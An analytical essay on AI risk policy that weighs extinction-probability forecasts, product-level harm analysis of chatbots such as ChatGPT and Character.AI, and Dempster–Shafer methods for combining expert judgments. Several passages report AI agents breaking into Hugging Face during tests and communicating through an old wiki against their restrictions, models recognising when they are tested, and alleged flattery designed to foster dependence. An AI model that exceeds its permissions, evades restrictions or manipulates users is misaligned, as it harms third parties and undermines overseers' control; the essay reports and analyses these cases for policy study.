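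Narayanan and Kapoor also think that scoring rules reward high estimates. Under the logarithmic score, explained below, a forecaster who gives an event zero probability receives an infinite penalty if it happens. They infer that an unsure forecaster should report the high end of the range. They state more accurately in a footnote that the forecaster does best by reporting the mean. Suppose someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. The median is 1 in 10,000, while the mean is about 1 in 300, or 34 times higher. The mean may misrepresent what this person would call a typical guess, but it is the right figure for cost-benefit analysis because the expected number of deaths depends on it.

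Other errors push estimates up or down, and titotal gives examples of each. A hypothetical friend called Ed puts the chance of the Yellowstone supervolcano erupting in the next 50 years at 5%, because a lower figure would feel overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so Ed's figure is 700 times too high. In 2015 the election analyst Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which was too low. Silver assumed a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages and multiplied them as though they were independent, but a candidate who gets through one stage is more likely to get through the next. A tiny p(doom) calculated by multiplying a string of doubtful steps may be too low for the same reason.

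Narayanan and Kapoor concede that forecasters may also underestimate the risk. They find the reasons for thinking so less persuasive, and set them aside because advocates of restrictions rely on high estimates. Setting them aside may be fair in a debate about which side must justify its position, but it does not help determine whether the estimates are too high or too low.

### What a track record could prove

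Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's past accuracy is no reason to trust an unexplained estimate of a rare event. In their thought experiment, forecasters F and G answer questions about two different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G gives 1% to an event whose real chance is one in a million.

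Two common rules for scoring F and G are the logarithmic (log) score and the Brier score. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. The Brier score is a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. F forecasts better than G only on the one question in 100 with a true probability below 1%, and only slightly better there. If ε is G's floor of 0.01, F's average advantage across all questions is about ε²/4, or 0.000025, under the log score and about ε³/3, or 0.0000003, under the Brier score. Luck on ordinary questions moves the scores by thousands of times as much. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F and G would each have to answer on the order of 100 million questions under the log score, or a trillion under the Brier score, for F to have a 95% chance of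 outscoring G. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of exaggerating rare risks.

Nearly all of those questions serve to average out the luck of two people who face different events. Forecasting tournaments normally put the same questions to everyone, and F and G then tie exactly whenever the true probability is 1% or more. Narayanan and Kapoor do not work out this case, but the calculation is short. On a question below 1%, F's average advantage under the log score is about ε/4, and the variance of the difference between the two scores also happens to be about ε/4. For a 95% chance that F comes out ahead, the number of such questions has to be about

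2.7 × (ε/4) / (ε/4)² = 10.8 / ε

which is roughly 1,100. The 2.7 is the square of 1.645, the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in one tail of a normal distribution. If only one question in 100 is that rare, the whole set needs about 110,000 questions. The same steps for the Brier score give about 800 and 80,000. In the table, only the first row comes from Narayanan and Kapoor.

| Questions | Log score | Brier score |
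|---|---|---|
| Different for each forecaster, all probabilities | about 100 million | about 1 trillion |
| Same for both, all probabilities | about 110,000 | about 80,000 |
| Same for both, all below 1% | about 1,100 | about 800 |

The last row is approximate, since only five or six of the 1,100 events would happen, but the order of magnitude is right. Larger disagreements take fewer questions to resolve. Suppose forecaster A gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance and forecaster B gives each one in a million. If A is right, the chance that none of them happens is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so seeing none would be strong evidence against A's forecast. Even one event would be very hard to reconcile with B's.

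A tournament with a thousand questions about rare events would be a big project, but not an absurd one. The organisers could ask whether each of several hundred dams will fail next year, or whether each of several dozen governments will fall to a coup. But skill at forecasting dam failures and coups may not carry over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point themselves with the example of an excellent election forecaster who predicts that aliens will land within a year. A good record on elections would not persuade anyone to believe that prediction. Their scoring argument therefore adds less than the figure of a trillion makes it seem. The main obstacle is the shortage of rare events that resemble AI extinction, which is the reference class problem again.

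Another obstacle is that nobody can score a forecast for 2100 today, and nobody would survive to score a correct forecast of extinction. Some researchers get around the delay by rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's answers. When forecasters predicted the effects of Covid policies, this method worked about as well as ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the method requires evidence that will lead careful people to the same answer. Without such evidence, forecasters may stay close to the last published median because they expect everyone else to do the same.

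Narayanan and Kapoor are much more favourable to forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark results or effects on the economy. These events happen often enough to give forecasters a record. The policies that depend on them, such as preparing for job losses, also restrict people less. The weak point is how the milestone is defined. In 2024 more than 1,300 people on the forecasting site Metaculus collectively put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%. The site defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought it mattered little, because exam results were a poor guide even to whether AI would replace workers. They would rather see forecasts of changes in the labour market or of military spending on AI.

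### Replies in defence of the numbers

Defenders of forecasting point out that governments already plan for dangers with hardly any precedent. Only one war has involved nuclear weapons, and states still have to decide how much to spend on preventing another. Defenders also value numerical forecasts because they show how opinion changes. On Metaculus, the collective probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, 2022, while press commentary was divided. The invasion began on February 24. This example supports forecasting wars, which are common and where events soon prove forecasters right or wrong, but it offers little support for an estimate of extinction by 2100.

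Probabilities can also expose contradictions, even without a track record. Suppose an official puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted attack that shuts down the power grid for a day, and says that such an attack would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. These figures can't all be right, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already makes the risk at least one in 100,000. The official has to change one of them, and would probably never have noticed the conflict if the estimates had been words such as "remote" and "concerning". The revised figures would be consistent but could still be wrong.

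Narayanan and Kapoor also think numbers are a poor way to communicate risk. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her views as techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times lower. But if Khan had called herself an optimist without giving a number, nobody would have known how much her use of the word differed from theirs.

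Critics of extinction probabilities prefer the blunt wording of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, although they reject its substance. The statement gives no probability and calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leaving out the figure avoids false precision, but a government that accepts the comparison still has to decide whether to spend as much on reducing AI risk as on pandemics, or a tenth as much.

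They worry partly about how officials would use a probability estimate. If a government believed there was even a 1% risk of losing billions of lives, they write, expected value reasoning would favor drastic steps such as stopping AI development. That inference is too quick, because whether a measure breaks even depends on how much of the risk it removes, not on the total risk.

### The burden of proof

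Instead of relying on extinction estimates, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend choosing policies that make sense across a range of possible risks and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They also write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). Another comment on the essay objected that the same uncertainty applies to this claim. If nobody can estimate the probability of extinction, it is hard to see how anyone can know that a restriction would raise it. The commenter accepted policies that help when the risk is small, but wanted them to help when it is large as well. Better defences against cyberattacks would pass both tests, but a long pause probably would not, because it would sacrifice a great deal if AI is safe.

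They answer that the burden of producing evidence falls on whoever wants to restrict others, not on those who want to be left alone. This familiar rule is sensible when an activity mainly affects those who choose it, but less convincing when the activity might kill bystanders. Reasonable people reject the belief that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, but reasonable people also reject the belief that it is safe, and a government that lets the work go on exposes them to a danger they never accepted. Either choice imposes a disputed belief on somebody, so the legitimacy principle cannot settle the matter without some view of how serious the danger is.

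Narayanan and Kapoor's later writing still demands evidence but puts more weight on the drawbacks of restriction and on other ways of reducing harm. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, treats AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, which can transform society without becoming a separate, superintelligent species. Their May 2026 post in the newsletter of the same name sets out a graded standard for interventions. An intervention is more "extraordinary", and needs a stronger justification, if it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They accept that precaution is sometimes right. Asking companies to let others test models before release ranks low on the scale, and they also consider export controls on chips modest. For most dangers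 they prefer resilience, meaning defences spread across society. They argue that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, so attempts to keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation would erode within months.

This is easier to apply than the position of 2024. A government could require accident reports on fairly thin evidence but would need much stronger evidence to halt development. But the scale measures only how burdensome a policy is and doesn't show how much evidence a given burden requires. That is most of what the two sides dispute when a danger may leave no chance to learn from experience. Derek Thompson, the journalist the post replies to, accepts much of their economic argument. But he thinks AI's risks are different because its abilities can surprise even the people who build it, and that this justifies government powers to keep dangerous products off the market.

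In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and used an old wiki to communicate in violation of their restrictions. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) looked for a middle ground between security specialists and the AI safety community. The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026) reports that they did not respond directly to Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%. They recommended continued work on alignment, controls that hold if alignment fails, AI tools for defenders, and plans for recovering from attacks. A government could adopt all of these measures without agreeing on a p(doom), but it would still have to decide how much to spend on each.

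Values seem to explain less of the disagreement than one might expect. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk. They paired arguments from opposite sides and found that 82% of the pairs reached incompatible conclusions. The two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and beliefs about what causes what. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about what present systems can do, but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. The study did not cover how much evidence each guest would want before restricting anyone, and values may matter more on that question.

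The speed of AI development especially affects how much proof of harm governments should require before acting. A government loses little by waiting for clear warning signs if they will appear years before serious danger, but a rule that requires demonstrated harm may take effect too late if AI could go from manageable to uncontrollable within months. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, reject a "fast takeoff" and therefore see no need to plan beyond the nearer future they describe until it arrives. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, this means new AI safety laws would be premature and aimed at the wrong targets.

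The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* challenges that expectation, disputing that AI progress has strict speed limits and that advanced AI would spread slowly. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects to inferring from gradual impacts that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. That inference uses past technologies as a reference class, although Narayanan and Kapoor deny that any reference class can yield a probability of AI extinction. They could fairly answer that electricity and the internet are better guides to how fast a technology spreads than to whether it causes human extinction. Even so, their advice to wait depends on a forecast about the pace of AI, which can be checked using the milestone forecasts they accept.

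## The case for judging specific products by the harm they can do

Someone who distrusts every estimate of extinction risk still has to decide which AI systems to restrict, and how. Many writers on AI policy argue that "AI" is too broad to regulate. A specific system has a design, a known group of users, a maker who can change it, and a record of what has gone wrong.

American state legislators introduced more than 1,200 bills on AI in 2025, and almost 150 became law. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, complain that the press calls all of this "AI legislation", although the bills cover subjects as different as faked videos, biased decision-making software and rogue AI. They advise legislators to identify the harm first and then the actor best placed to prevent it, who could be anyone from a chip manufacturer to the end user. Vague laws also tend to fail in court. Federal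 judges blocked election deepfake laws in Hawaii and California because their broad scope could suppress parody and satire.

Once legislators have identified a harm, they must still decide how to regulate it. To outlaw biased hiring software, they must choose among at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible. If they ban the software altogether, people with their own biases will make the hiring decisions instead.

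### One class of system in place of "AI"

Newport applied this approach to the extinction warnings of September 2026. He argued that Hubinger, who wrote that AI could kill all humans, was really referring to agents built on large language models. Such an agent is an ordinary computer program that repeats three steps. It sends the model a prompt that describes the goal and current situation and requests the next action, carries out that action, and updates its record of the situation.

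Nobody worries about most of these agents. Millions of programmers use them to write and correct code. Newport cites an OpenAI scan of "tens of millions" of records of coding agents at work, which found no high-severity incidents. If OpenAI scanned at least ten million records and would have caught every such incident, the true rate is very probably below 3 per ten million records. But catching every incident is hard, and OpenAI was checking its own product.

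Newport is concerned about agents with four further properties. They have tools and information for computer hacking, and their model has lost the guardrails that would make it refuse dangerous requests. The program has few or no checks on the actions it will carry out, and it runs for long periods, sometimes days, without supervision and never stops trying. Newport thinks the agents in the hacking incidents of summer 2026 fit this description. He proposes that companies stop building such agents, which he expects to cost almost no revenue.

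A regulator could check for each of these properties, so the proposal is far easier to act on than a warning about AI in general. But autonomy is becoming a common selling point. OpenAI began rolling out Dots, a system of autonomous agents in ChatGPT, around the start of October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). A ban would therefore have to target the combination of autonomy, hacking tools and missing guardrails, which companies have a good reason to create in tests. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) want testers to build better hacking systems so that defenders learn early what attackers will soon be able to do.

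Newport's proposal and this one conflict less if the rule restricts where such agents run. The summer's agents did damage because they reached other people's computers. Requiring companies to test such agents on an isolated network would preserve the early warning and remove most of the exposure, but a company would have to show that its isolation works better than OpenAI's did.

Newport makes a separate and much more contested claim, that agents of this kind cannot lead to superintelligence. In a follow-up essay, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he writes that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, that enlarging language models will not be enough, and that people should expect "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". Hubinger and Irving disagree, and Newport offers little support beyond asserting that many technical innovations are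 still missing.

His proposal doesn't depend on this claim. If he is wrong about superintelligence, the reasons to stop building these agents become stronger. But the ban might then be much too narrow, because an AI system that improves its own design may not need hacking tools to become dangerous.

### How to measure the added risk

Once an analyst has picked out a system, the next job is to work out what difference it makes. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a six-step method for estimating marginal risk, adapted from computer security. They designed it for open models, which raise the question sharply because a developer cannot take them back after release or see what people do with them. They tried it on two kinds of misuse:

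| Step | Finding weaknesses in software | Faking sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the threat and who would carry it out | Hackers, small groups or states automate the search for flaws | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of acquaintances or public figures |
| 2. Establish the risk without open models | Attackers have long had automated search tools | Photoshop and face-swapping tools exist; one Telegram bot produced over 100,000 images |
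| 3. List the existing defences | Layered security, and rewards for people who report flaws | Websites can remove images, but the software runs on ordinary devices |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding this way | Non-experts can now depict a chosen person, and there are documented victims |
| 5. Judge how easily new defences could follow | Defenders can use the same models and have better access to their own systems | Very difficult, although sites can act against models tailored to this use |
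| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders keep the better tools and use them | People will go on misusing models already released |
| Marginal risk in early 2024 | Low | Considerable |

The second and third steps prevent two common ways of overstating a model's risk. A model that repeats biological facts available on Wikipedia adds little danger, even if the facts look alarming in a transcript. If existing filters catch the fraudulent emails a model writes, the model adds less danger than it seems to. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete. They added that an incomplete study may still be right, but it cannot show on its own that open models have increased the risk.

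The table also shows how quickly a result can go out of date. The "low" in the first column depended on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. After the break-ins of summer 2026, which involved closed models, an analyst would have to redo the fourth step.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with the tools people already have. A comparison made on the day of release also cannot show how a model will behave later, because users can retrain an open model and weaken its protections, and the most capable models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The proposed remedy is to specify in advance which changes would trigger a new comparison.

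Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not weigh a model's risks against its benefits and covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of. In a footnote, they set aside scenarios in which AI takes over, calling them speculative. A finding of low marginal risk from this method is therefore not evidence against the fears of Hubinger or Coxon.

### Safety in the model and safety in its use

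Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers can't avoid this work by building a model that refuses to do harm, because in most cases of misuse the model has too little information about its situation. A fraudulent email may say only that a project is due and that the recipient should open the attachment. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model isn't given. Ensuring that the model never helps a fraudster would require it to refuse to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather rely on email scanners and lists of dangerous websites, which work equally well on frauds that people write by hand.

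They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to make whatever the user intends. They first included faked sexual images of adults, but removed them after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine who has consented. Many developers block all nudity anyway, and users lose much less from that than they would if developers blocked all emails.

A reply from May 2024, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects to any blanket rule about where safety measures belong, because some work best in the model and others in the surrounding product or the setting in which people use it. The disagreement is partly about Narayanan and Kapoor's headline, since they do not call work on the model useless and were writing mainly about people who misuse AI. They agree that it makes sense to study the model itself when the danger is that users rely on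 bad medical or legal advice.

In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Korzekwa (2023) makes the more basic complaint that many proposals for regulating advanced AI "fail to confront the technical and strategic realities of safely creating powerful AI". One such reality is that a system can do damage before anyone sells it, as the summer's agents did during tests. A harm analysis can treat a test as one of the system's uses, but a law that applies only when a product goes on the market would come too late. The timing of the analysis therefore matters as much as its quality.

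### Chatbots and users in distress

Conversations about suicide are a hard case for the method, because the numbers are large and the most important ones are missing. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Another 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the groups. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, as ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reported, so the first group comes to

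800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1.2 million people a week.

By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The update gave no new estimate of the share of users in distress. If that share was still 0.15%, the number had risen to about 1.35 million.

The share is uncertain. OpenAI warns that it has to tolerate some false alarms in its detection, which is a serious problem when the target is rare. Suppose the true share is 0.10%, and the system detects 80% of those people but also wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else. It would then flag 0.15% of all users, and almost half of those flags would be false alarms.

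Even a perfect count of people in distress would include many, and perhaps mostly, people who might have been in distress without ChatGPT. The World Health Organization estimates that more than 720,000 people die by suicide each year, about 9 in every 100,000. At that rate, a group of 800 million people would have about 72,000 suicides a year even if the chatbot had no effect. If it raised or lowered the rate by 1%, there would be about 720 more or fewer deaths a year. ChatGPT's users differ from the world's population in age and many other ways, so these figures only indicate the scale. Changes of 1% would be very hard to detect in national statistics.

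The effect depends on how the chatbot responds in those conversations. OpenAI tested the new model on more than 1,000 conversations chosen because they were difficult, and it responded as intended in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI states that error rates on such tests do not represent ordinary use. The claim that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help 9% of the time, which ABC7 News repeated, is therefore a misreading of the results. For the same reason, it would be a mistake to multiply 9% by 1.2 million and conclude that 108,000 conversations a week go badly.

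To illustrate the rest of the calculation with invented rates, suppose 1% of the 1.2 million receive a seriously bad reply in a given week, and one in 1,000 of those replies leads to a suicide attempt that would not otherwise have happened. That makes 12 additional attempts a week. If one in 100,000 of the good replies prevents an attempt, they would prevent about 12, and ChatGPT's net effect would be about zero. It would considerably benefit public health if good replies were ten times as effective, and do more harm than good if they were a tenth as effective. OpenAI has published no estimate of either rate, and nobody outside the company can say which of these scenarios is closest to the truth.

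Deciding to improve the product requires much less information than deciding to ban it. OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 update reduced the rate of replies that fell short of its standards on suicide and self-harm by 65%. If seriously bad replies and the harm they cause fell by the same proportion, the update would prevent about eight suicide attempts a week in this example, or 400 a year. That benefit is the same whether or not the chatbot does more good than harm overall. However, OpenAI measured the 65% itself, against its own rules, and the clinicians it consulted agreed with one another on only 71–77% of judgments about what a good reply was.

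Each part of the calculation suggests something a company or regulator could do:

- keep minors on a restricted version, and interrupt very long sessions;
- send conversations about suicide to the safest available model, and test it on long conversations as well as short ones;
- show crisis helplines, and alert a parent or a contact whom an adult user has chosen;
- give outside researchers enough data to estimate how often replies help and how often they do harm.

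OpenAI has done some version of most of the first three. In August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, which Fortune (2026) described as a version for users aged 13 to 17 with stronger restrictions on content about suicide and self-harm. Alerts to parents were one of its main protections. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October, rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. The chatbot refused explicit sexual roleplay, as advertised, but no alert arrived when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's.

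OpenAI responded that the alerts can take several hours to start working after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have ended too soon. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alert, and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported both replies in *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), drawing on Reuters. The disagreement is small, and anyone could check it by linking a few dozen accounts, waiting three days and running the test again. Parents would also want to know about the delay, since a teenager could be in crisis before the alerts start working.

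The rating is harder to defend than the test results. Keeping all teenagers off ChatGPT would protect them from its bad replies but deprive them of its benefits, and some would switch to chatbots with fewer protections. According to OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, building skills or productivity. That figure does not measure how much they gain. A full marginal-risk analysis would compare ChatGPT for Teens with whatever those teenagers would use instead.

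OpenAI's figures on how long teenagers use ChatGPT provide only limited reassurance. Teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average, and less than 2% use it for more than three hours without a break, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). If the harm falls mainly on that small group, the average is a poor measure of it. OpenAI also reported that nearly half of the teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break stopped or paused within five minutes, but without a comparison group, we can't tell how many would have done so anyway.

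Courts are now examining the same product. In August 2025 the family of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI over his death, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to take his own life. In October 2026 eight states filed separate but coordinated suits. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states' main accusation is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. The states also allege that it designed some models to flatter users and imitate emotion so that users would become dependent on them. These are allegations, and it will be hard to establish what would have happened to each person without the chatbot, which was only a guess in the calculation.

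### Character.AI

Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented companions, faced similar lawsuits earlier. In 2024 a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and other families later sued too. In late 2025 the company barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. Product-level analysis supports this kind of restriction because it protects a vulnerable group and leaves the service available to everyone else. However, the company imposed it only after the deaths, and it depends on reliable age checks and does not protect vulnerable adults.

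Lawsuits can push a company like this to make its product safer, but they protect people poorly if the company cannot pay for the harm it does. At $10 million per death, a company with $30 million left could pay for only three deaths. The product may also outlast the company. If another company bought it, a legal limit on minors' use would bind the new owner, but a promise by the old management might not.

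### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Lennard and other critics believe that warnings of extinction draw attention away from cases like these. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested one version of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (*PNAS*, 2025). They ran three preregistered survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and then reported how much various dangers worried them.

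In a survey, headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about immediate harms such as bias. The result is more convincing because participants were much more concerned about the immediate harms to begin with, so that concern had plenty of room to fall. The two worries do not seem to compete, at least among the public and over the length of a survey.

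People can become more worried about two things at once, but a legislative committee that spends time on one has less time for the other. The experiments did not cover legislators' time, newspaper space or research funding, where competition is much more likely. They also measured the effect of a few headlines, not of several years of coverage. Extinction research takes money from work on chatbots and hiring software only if its donors would otherwise have funded that work, and they might have given to pandemic preparedness instead.

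Curl and Rozenshtein report that nearly all states have banned sexual deepfakes made without consent, and that over half have laws on deceptive AI-generated material in election campaigns. Legislators passed many of these laws while warnings of extinction were already common. This is some indirect evidence against a strong version of the distraction claim, although they might have passed even more such laws without the warnings. The two concerns can also reinforce each other. The states suing OpenAI over harm to children cited the summer's hacking in their complaints as evidence about the company's safety claims, and Iowa added a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents.

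Newport argues that the distraction occurs inside the companies. He says people who believe that humanity's fate depends on winning a race to superintelligence will care less about the damage they do on the way, and he blames this attitude for the reckless hacking tests. He concedes that OpenAI may also have wanted a good result to impress investors before selling shares to the public. Separating these motives would require the companies' internal records, rather than a public survey, to show which safety work they postponed and what they did instead.

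## The case for replacing the single probability

Product-level analysis works best on systems that already have users and a record of accidents, so it is less suited to an unprecedented AI catastrophe. Some analysts think governments should still plan for one, but without reducing the danger to a single probability. They would either describe the evidence more fully or choose policies that would have tolerable results in several different futures.

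### Chance and ignorance

Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) that a p(doom) mixes up chance and ignorance. When someone rolls a die, chance determines which face lands up, while ignorance is not knowing what is on the faces. Research can reduce the ignorance, but it can't predict the roll of a fair die. Lohn thinks most of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe is ignorance, because there are no past AI catastrophes to count.

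He asks readers to imagine a six-sided die with three sides hidden. One visible side has a star and the other two are blank. Only one side is known to have a star, so the evidence supports rolling a star to a degree of 1/6. As many as four sides could have stars, so rolling a star is plausible to a degree of 4/6. If the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3.

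Lohn summarises evidence like this in a triplet, [C, N, I], whose parts add up to 1. For AI, C is certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. For the die, with a star in place of the catastrophe, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. It gives three measures:

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

probability = C / (C + N)

Belief and Plausibility are terms from Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence. Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. If there is no ignorance, Belief, Plausibility and probability are equal.

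The probability formula leaves out I, which amounts to assuming that the hidden sides are like the visible ones. Another player might give each hidden side an even chance of having a star and get 2.5/6, or about 42%. The visible sides don't show which player is right, and someone who hears only "33%" can't tell that half the die is hidden.

The formula can also fail badly. In another of Lohn's examples, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The jury then has 80% Belief in his guilt, but the other 20% isn't evidence of innocence, since an unreliable witness may still accuse the right person, so the triplet is [0.8, 0, 0.2]. Lohn says the probability of guilt must be above 80%, with no basis for saying how far above. But his formula gives 0.8/0.8, or 100%, and would give the same result for a witness who was 10% reliable. The conversion makes sense only when there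 is evidence on both sides.

### What one number can hide

A group of forecasters whom researchers chose for their concern about AI put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25%. Lohn shows that experts who know very different amounts could give this same figure. An expert with the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] has all the relevant information and thinks the outcome is a matter of chance. An expert with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] knows almost nothing, and the little evidence available favors no catastrophe by three to one. This second expert's Belief is 0.1% and Plausibility is 99.7%.

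An official should treat the two experts' advice differently, because more research would not help the expert with no ignorance but could greatly change the other's view. If new evidence raised C from 0.001 to 0.003 and left N unchanged, the second expert's probability would rise from 25% to 50%.

A sceptical group in the same study put the risk at 0.1%, 250 times lower than the concerned group's estimate. Lohn notes that both groups could still have the same Belief. The sceptics' triplet might be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then agree about the evidence for catastrophe but disagree about how much evidence there was for safety. Lohn presents this only as a mathematical possibility. The groups' stated reasons suggest that they disagreed about both. The concerned forecasters pointed to intelligent species that had driven others extinct,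 while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes usually happen slowly.

Lohn recommends that policymakers continue to ask for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. This would take almost no extra effort. Risk analysts already use a simpler version, a rating of the "strength of knowledge" behind an estimate. According to *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), the rating helps decision-makers choose whether to gather more data or go ahead, and a low rating does not mean that the assessors did poor work.

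### Combining two experts

It is harder to decide what to do with several experts' answers. Lohn supposes that expert A is 15% certain of catastrophe and expert B is 20% certain. If neither admits any ignorance, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.20, 0.80, 0]. The analyst multiplies each part of A's view by each part of B's:

| | B: catastrophe (0.20) | B: no catastrophe (0.80) |
|---|---|---|
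| **A: catastrophe (0.15)** | 0.03, agreement | 0.12, conflict |
| **A: no catastrophe (0.85)** | 0.17, conflict | 0.68, agreement |

The conflict adds up to 0.29. Yager's rule counts it as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Dempster's rule discards it and divides the remaining parts by 1 − 0.29, or 0.71, so that they again add up to 1, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. From the same expert opinions, plausibility is therefore 32% under Yager's rule and 4.2% under Dempster's.

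Other choices change the result just as much. An analyst could treat the 85% and 80% as ignorance instead of certainty that there will be no catastrophe. They could also rate each expert as 30% reliable, multiply C and N by 0.3, and move the rest to ignorance. When both experts have read the same evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which multiplies their figures for each outcome, takes the square root of each product, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

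| Treatment of the two experts | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Remainder is ignorance, either rule | 32% | 100% |
| No ignorance, Yager's rule | 3% | 32% |
| No ignorance, Dempster's rule | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| No ignorance, logarithmic pooling | 17% | 17% |
| Each 30% reliable, Yager's rule | 7.6% | 59% |
| Each 30% reliable, Dempster's rule | 7.8% | 58% |

Dempster's rule gives 4.2%, which is lower than either expert's figure. This happens because the rule treats the experts as independent and in effect starts from even odds, so an opinion of 15% counts as strong evidence against catastrophe. If both experts had instead started at 0.1%, and separate discoveries had raised one to 15% and the other to 20%, Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, would put the combined risk at about 98%. Real AI experts mostly read the same papers, so the most sensible summary is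 probably close to 17%.

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed that Dempster's rule can produce absurd results when there are more than two outcomes. Suppose one expert is 99% certain that AI will bring prosperity, another is 99% certain that it will stagnate, and each gives the remaining 1% to extinction. Extinction is the only outcome both consider possible, so the rule gives it a Belief of 100%. Yager's rule gives extinction 0.01% and assigns the rest to ignorance, which is much more reasonable. Sandia National Laboratories' *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* surveys many other rules for handling conflict. Lohn acknowledges that no rule is always best and calls the variety of results an important shortcoming.

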